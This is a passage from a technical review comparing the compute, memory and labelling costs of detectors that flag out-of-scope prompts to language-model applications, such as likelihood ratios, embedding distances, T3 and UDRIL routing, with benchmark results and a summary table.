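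The likelihood ratio needs about 23 times as many operations as a distance score with the 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model. At two bytes per parameter, its two 7-billion-parameter models take up 28 GB of memory, compared with 1.2 GB for the embedding model.

Comparing the prompt with the reference set adds almost no computation. Calculating the distances from one embedding of 1,024 numbers to 40,000 stored ones takes about 80 million operations, or 0.03% of the number needed to compute the embedding.

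Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant is a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 300-token replies. Reading a 200-token prompt and answering it takes 7 trillion operations. The embedding detector adds about 3% to that, and a likelihood ratio with two separate models adds 80%. A detector that runs before the assistant saves all 7 trillion operations each time it stops a prompt, so the embedding detector reduces total computation if it stops more than about 3.4% of prompts.

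### When the application already does part of the work

A developer who already has a fine-tuned model, as Zhang and colleagues envisage, does not need to train one, but the detector still has to run both the fine-tuned model and the base model on every prompt. If the application already runs the fine-tuned model on each prompt, the detector adds only the base model's 2.8 trillion operations.

The two likelihoods are comparable only if both models receive the same context. In an assistant's input, a customer's message usually follows a system prompt and any earlier messages, so the base model has to process those too, which makes its pass longer.

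A LoRA adapter cuts memory use from 28 GB to a little over 14 GB, because one copy of the base model can serve as both models, with the adapter switched on for one pass and off for the other. The number of operations stays at 5.6 trillion. The adapter changes the vectors from the first layer it modifies onward, so the second pass can't reuse most of the first pass's results.

Reusing the vectors that the serving model computes as it reads the prompt takes the least computation. Llama-2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a Mahalanobis distance on one such vector takes about 34 million operations, or roughly 0.001% of the model's own pass. This method requires access to the model's internal values, which companies that host models rarely provide.

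These vectors may also be less useful than those of a model trained to produce embeddings. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested ten detectors with several versions of the same language models. One version was trained to fill in hidden tokens, and another was also trained to place related texts close together. Using the last token's vector and averaging over all the detectors and twelve tests, the extra training raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.81 for LLaMA-2, but only from about 0.76 to 0.79 for LLaMA-3 and Mistral. Even the first version had training that an ordinary serving model lacks, so a builder should test the serving model's own vectors before relying on them.

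### Checking text while a model writes it

A detector's operation count doesn't directly predict the delay it adds, because the detector can sometimes use hardware that would otherwise be idle. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to check replies as the model writes them. vLLM's main process is mostly idle while other processes generate tokens. T3 intercepts the text in the main process, computes embeddings of it on the same graphics processor (GPU) that is generating the reply, and can stop the reply partway through.

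Checking every 20 tokens with 32 requests per batch, T3 increased total running time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The test used an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU whose 141 GB of memory can hold a language model and three embedding models. T3 would have less spare capacity on a smaller or busier GPU. Reduced spare capacity may also explain the increase from 1.5% to 6%.

T3 does substantial computation despite its low overhead. A 300-token reply needs 15 checks. If each check reads the reply from the beginning, one embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters processes 2,400 tokens in total, which takes 2.9 trillion operations. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 4.2 trillion to write the reply. Generation is often limited by how fast the GPU can read parameters from memory, which leaves arithmetic capacity for other work.

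These figures are for monitoring generated text, but a prompt detector normally runs once, before generation starts. Ganguly and colleagues also timed T3 on finished text, and it took 60 to 155 milliseconds on an H200 with batches of up to 64. DuoGuard was faster, while Llama Guard took over a second.

T3 finds an unusual text much harder to detect when it is alone in a batch of 32 than when it is among thousands like it, so the 6% overhead does not come with the near-perfect AUROC that T3 achieves on collections of offensive posts.

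### Sending only doubtful prompts to a large model

Another way to save computation is to let a small model handle the clear cases. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa et al., 2025) tested such a system, called UDRIL. DistilBERT first chooses the most likely supported intent. A second component tries to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from a stored set of typical ones, and treats a large error as a sign of uncertainty. If the error exceeds a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B receives DistilBERT's three best guesses with a description of each, and either picks one or declares the prompt out of scope.

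Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on five requests per intent, without collecting any out-of-scope examples. Each request appears twice in the training data. For the shop, "My casserole lid arrived cracked" might first appear with a list of intents that includes the correct answer, damaged goods. It would then appear with three randomly chosen wrong intents, such as gift cards, opening hours and oven temperatures, and the correct answer would be "out of scope".

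These negatives take almost no effort to make, but many are easier than real ones. With a real one, such as a question about a garden bench, Llama would receive DistilBERT's three most plausible intents, perhaps delivery, order tracking and stock, which all sound reasonable.

The system reached these F1 scores on three public datasets of real chatbot requests and on 6,492 requests from the researchers' own company, Telepathy Labs:

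| Requests sent to the fine-tuned Llama | Average F1, public datasets | F1, company data |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| Moderate number | 0.752 | 0.857 |
| Many | 0.761 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 |

Sending every request to Llama was no better than sending many of them. On the company's data, even the setting that used the least compute scored within 0.005 of the best. Fine-tuning mattered more there. Without it, F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as more requests went to Llama.

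Depending on the threshold, 70% to 96% of out-of-scope requests reached Llama on a dataset from a fitness-supplement shop, 84% to 98% on one from a mattress shop, and 79% to 98% on one from an online gaming service. DistilBERT misclassified all the rest, because it can only choose a supported intent. At the threshold that sent the fewest requests to Llama, the system therefore missed at least 30% of the supplement shop's out-of-scope requests, however accurate Llama was.

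Zaera and colleagues report no measured saving in time or money, but their other figures put an upper limit on it. About 68% of the gaming service's test requests were out of scope. At the lowest routing level, at least 54% of all requests went to Llama, so the system avoided at most 46% of the calls. At the highest level, at least 67% went to Llama and at most 33% were avoided. Applications with fewer unexpected prompts can save more. A 200-token prompt takes about 0.03 trillion operations in DistilBERT and 3.2 trillion in Llama, without counting the intent descriptions. If only 20% of prompts go to Llama, the average is about 0.67 trillion operations per prompt, roughly a fifth of what sending them all would take.

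The accuracy would still be too low for an application that refuses every flagged prompt. When every company request was sent to the fine-tuned Llama, it flagged 69.8% of the out-of-scope ones, but only 50.8% of the requests it flagged were out of scope.

### Better embeddings or a more complicated detector?

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 algorithms on eight datasets. It treated one class of each dataset as unexpected and trained the detectors on 70% of the remaining texts. Three of the algorithms are end-to-end, meaning they learn directly from the text. The other 16 pair each of eight general-purpose detectors with embeddings from either BERT or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

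The table gives AUROC for DATE, which is the best end-to-end method on average, and for two of the general-purpose detectors, LOF and LUNAR. DATE trains a language model to recognise which words have been replaced in the expected texts. LOF (local outlier factor) compares how crowded the space is around a text with how crowded it is around the text's neighbours. LUNAR passes distances between neighbours to a small neural network.

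| Unexpected class | DATE | LOF, BERT | LOF, OpenAI | LUNAR, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World news, AG News | 0.812 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.923 |
| Entertainment, BBC News | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Food, N24News | 0.749 | 0.670 | 0.781 | 0.832 |
| Messages expressing fear | 0.629 | 0.544 | 0.730 | 0.933 |
| Negative Yelp reviews | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.945 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.519 | 0.496 | 0.616 | 0.647 |
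| Email spam | 0.970 | 0.748 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| SMS spam | 0.940 | 0.719 | 0.786 | 0.719 |

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors on transformer embeddings consistently outperform end-to-end methods. Their results support this for OpenAI's embeddings, except on spam, but not for BERT's. DATE, an end-to-end method, beats LOF with BERT embeddings on six of the eight datasets, and averages an AUROC of 0.77 to LOF's 0.69. With OpenAI's embeddings, LOF averages 0.82. So a builder with a simple detector and a weak embedding model should try a better embedding model before training a more complicated detector.

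DATE's success on spam is harder to explain. Li and colleagues attribute it to short texts with distinctive words, such as the phone numbers and urgent phrases in SMS spam. But DATE did far worse than LUNAR on the messages expressing fear, which come from a dataset with equally short texts and, by the paper's measure, even more distinctive words.

The better embeddings took longer to compute. In a separate timing test on AG News, LUNAR took 0.38 seconds per text and had an AUROC of 0.907 with OpenAI's embeddings, compared with 0.08 seconds and 0.790 with BERT's. Film reviews are about seven times as long as AG News texts, but computing an OpenAI embedding took 0.27 seconds for either, so fixed delays probably account for most of that time. Shortening the OpenAI embeddings from 3,072 numbers to 768 made LOF slower and lowered its AUROC on AG News from 0.896 to 0.798.

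Xiao and Fan also found little benefit in training a deep network on top of embeddings. An autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct expected examples) had an average AUROC of 0.789 across all embeddings, compared with 0.783 for LOF and 0.777 for nearest-neighbour distance. With the best embedding for each dataset, nearest-neighbour distance scored highest, at 0.907. These best-embedding scores are optimistic for every detector because the embeddings were chosen by their test results.

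Embedding scores are poor at detecting differences that barely change a text's topic or style. When positive film reviews were the expected class, nearest-neighbour distance averaged only 0.57 on IMDB. In *TAD-Bench* (2025), simple detectors using embeddings from BERT and the small model MiniLM had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.60 on hate speech and offensive language. But nearest-neighbour distance with MiniLM reached 0.97 on email spam.

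Prompting a language model can work better in such cases. Xiao and Fan gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 100 expected texts and asked them to rate ten new ones at a time. Mistral reached 0.82 on the sentiment of SST-2 reviews, where no embedding method exceeded 0.56. But across all twelve tests, the two prompted models averaged about 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the embedding methods. Llama scored exactly 0.500 on three tests, which is what a model would get by giving every text the same rating. Some of these failures may therefore come from small models handling a complicated prompt badly, and a stronger model could do much better.

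Extra computation can partly make up for missing labels. The likelihood ratio does this on CLINC150, but a much smaller encoder fine-tuned with intent labels is more accurate on that dataset.

### Costs outside the GPU

Labelling takes people's time. Zaera and colleagues had 6,492 requests labelled by hand, each with one of 42 intents. At 30 seconds per request, that would take about 54 hours. Detectors that train without labels still need a clean reference set, but T3's results show that it can be small. Every detector, even one trained only on expected prompts, also needs some labelled unexpected prompts for testing.

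Fine-tuning takes relatively little computation. Suppose the shop trains a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 2,000 questions of 200 tokens each, with ten passes through the data. LoRA training takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 112,000 trillion operations. Scoring 20,000 prompts with the likelihood ratio takes the same amount, so in a busy application, running the detector soon takes more computation than training it.

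Each retraining also needs new examples, a new threshold and another round of tests. In UDRIL, Llama receives only DistilBERT's three best guesses, so DistilBERT has to learn a new intent before Llama can choose it. This contradicts the argument by UDRIL's developers that new intents need no extra work because Llama can read an updated description.

Reviewing false alarms can take much longer than running the detector. For an application with 100,000 prompts a day, each 200 tokens long, and a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, the likelihood ratio would use about 47 minutes of GPU time a day, and the small embedding model 2 minutes. At the 2% false-alarm rate considered earlier, reviewing a day's flags by hand takes about 35 hours. A detector that halved the false alarms without missing more unexpected prompts would easily justify 45 extra minutes of GPU time.

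A small company that handles a few hundred prompts a day would have to keep a large GPU available around the clock to compute the likelihood ratio, even though the GPU would be idle most of the time. A small embedding model can run on an ordinary processor.

### The families side by side

The passes in this table are those the detector itself needs, without counting the application's reply.

| Family | Data needed | Passes per prompt | Strongest setting | Weakest setting |
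|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Expected prompts to set the threshold | One language model | Gibberish suffixes | Fluent prompts on the wrong topic |
| Distance between frozen embeddings | Unlabelled reference set | One encoder | Text from another domain | New topics in a familiar style |
| Likelihood ratio | Unlabelled reference set for fine-tuning | Two language models, or one extra if the fine-tuned model serves the application | Unsupported requests when there are no labels | Broad reference sets; garbled text |
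| Distance in a fine-tuned encoder | Reference set with intent labels | One encoder | Unsupported intents in a familiar style | Text from another domain that shares features with the trained classes |
| T3 | Unlabelled reference set | Three encoders | Groups of texts in an unfamiliar genre | Single outliers; harmful requests in ordinary wording |
| Transitions between layers | Unlabelled reference set and existing autoencoders | One language model, plus an autoencoder at each layer | News on a different subject | Many narrow intents, as in CLINC150 |
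| Classifier with negatives | Expected and unexpected examples | One classifier | Prompts similar to the negatives | Kinds of prompt missing from the negatives |
| Prompted language model | Description of the scope | One language model | New applications with no past prompts | Disguised requests, with some models |
| Routing, as in UDRIL | Intent labels and descriptions | One small classifier, plus a language model for doubtful prompts | Mostly clear, supported requests | Unexpected prompts that the small classifier accepts with confidence |
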